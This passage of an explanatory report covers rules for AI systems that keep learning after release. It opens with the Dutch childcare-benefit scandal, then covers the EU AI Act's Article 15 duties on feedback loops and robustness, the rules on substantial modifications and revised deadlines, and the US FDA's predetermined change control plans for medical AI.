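In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning system to find errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) reports that the system used nationality as a risk factor and gave non-Dutch citizens higher risk scores. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums. Some fell into poverty, and some parents lost custody of their children. The affected parents, who numbered at least 35,000, could not understand the decisions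 well enough to challenge them.

The cause was the choice of risk factor, not malformed input, but the case shows why refunds may come too late to undo the harm. A person should confirm the mistake before the insurer asks for money back. Its letter to the customer should explain the mistake and how to object. The insurer might also decide not to reclaim small sums it overpaid through its own fault.

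### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has rules for systems that continue to learn, but they apply only to those it classes as high-risk. Its high-risk insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so an assistant that pays luggage claims is probably not covered. Chatbot providers have a separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

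For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 15* sets out three relevant duties:

- Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems. A failing mail gateway would fall under this duty.
- Providers of systems that continue to learn must remove the risk of feedback loops or make it as small as they can. In such a loop, an output that may be biased affects what the system later receives as input. Providers must also take measures against any loops that remain.
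- Systems must resist unauthorised attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

The suitcase error is a feedback loop in the ordinary sense, because an overpayment gets five stars and becomes a training example. It is less clear whether the error is also a "biased" output in the legal sense. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15, and Deman argues that the Act leaves a gap for bias that emerges only once a system is in use. Updating in batches is unlikely to avoid the rule, at least in Spain, where AESIA applies it to periodic retraining as well as automatic learning.

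The Act also treats planned and unplanned changes differently. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the original law, contains this definition, and the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to it. The European Commission says such a modification may require a new conformity assessment. A provider should therefore describe in advance what its updates may change, within what limits and after which tests.

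The dates changed in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as health insurance pricing;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

For most systems already in use by the relevant date, the rules apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

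Providers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for monitoring them after release. The Act's introductory text, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn, and calls for serious incidents to be reported to the authorities. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. Technical standards are late too. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so providers had no finished standard for robustness.

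### Planned changes to medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" medical algorithms, which did not change after approval. A law of December 2022 now lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI devices. It recommends a plan with three parts:

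1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission, and these can include changes outside the plan. The guidance itself is not binding, although the law behind it is. The December 2024 version covered both changes that people make and "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically. The FDA may also require a manufacturer to notify it if a device stops working as intended under the plan.

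The law also guards against slow drift. Some manufacturers gain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device had a change plan, they must compare the new device with the earlier one as it was before any changes under that plan.
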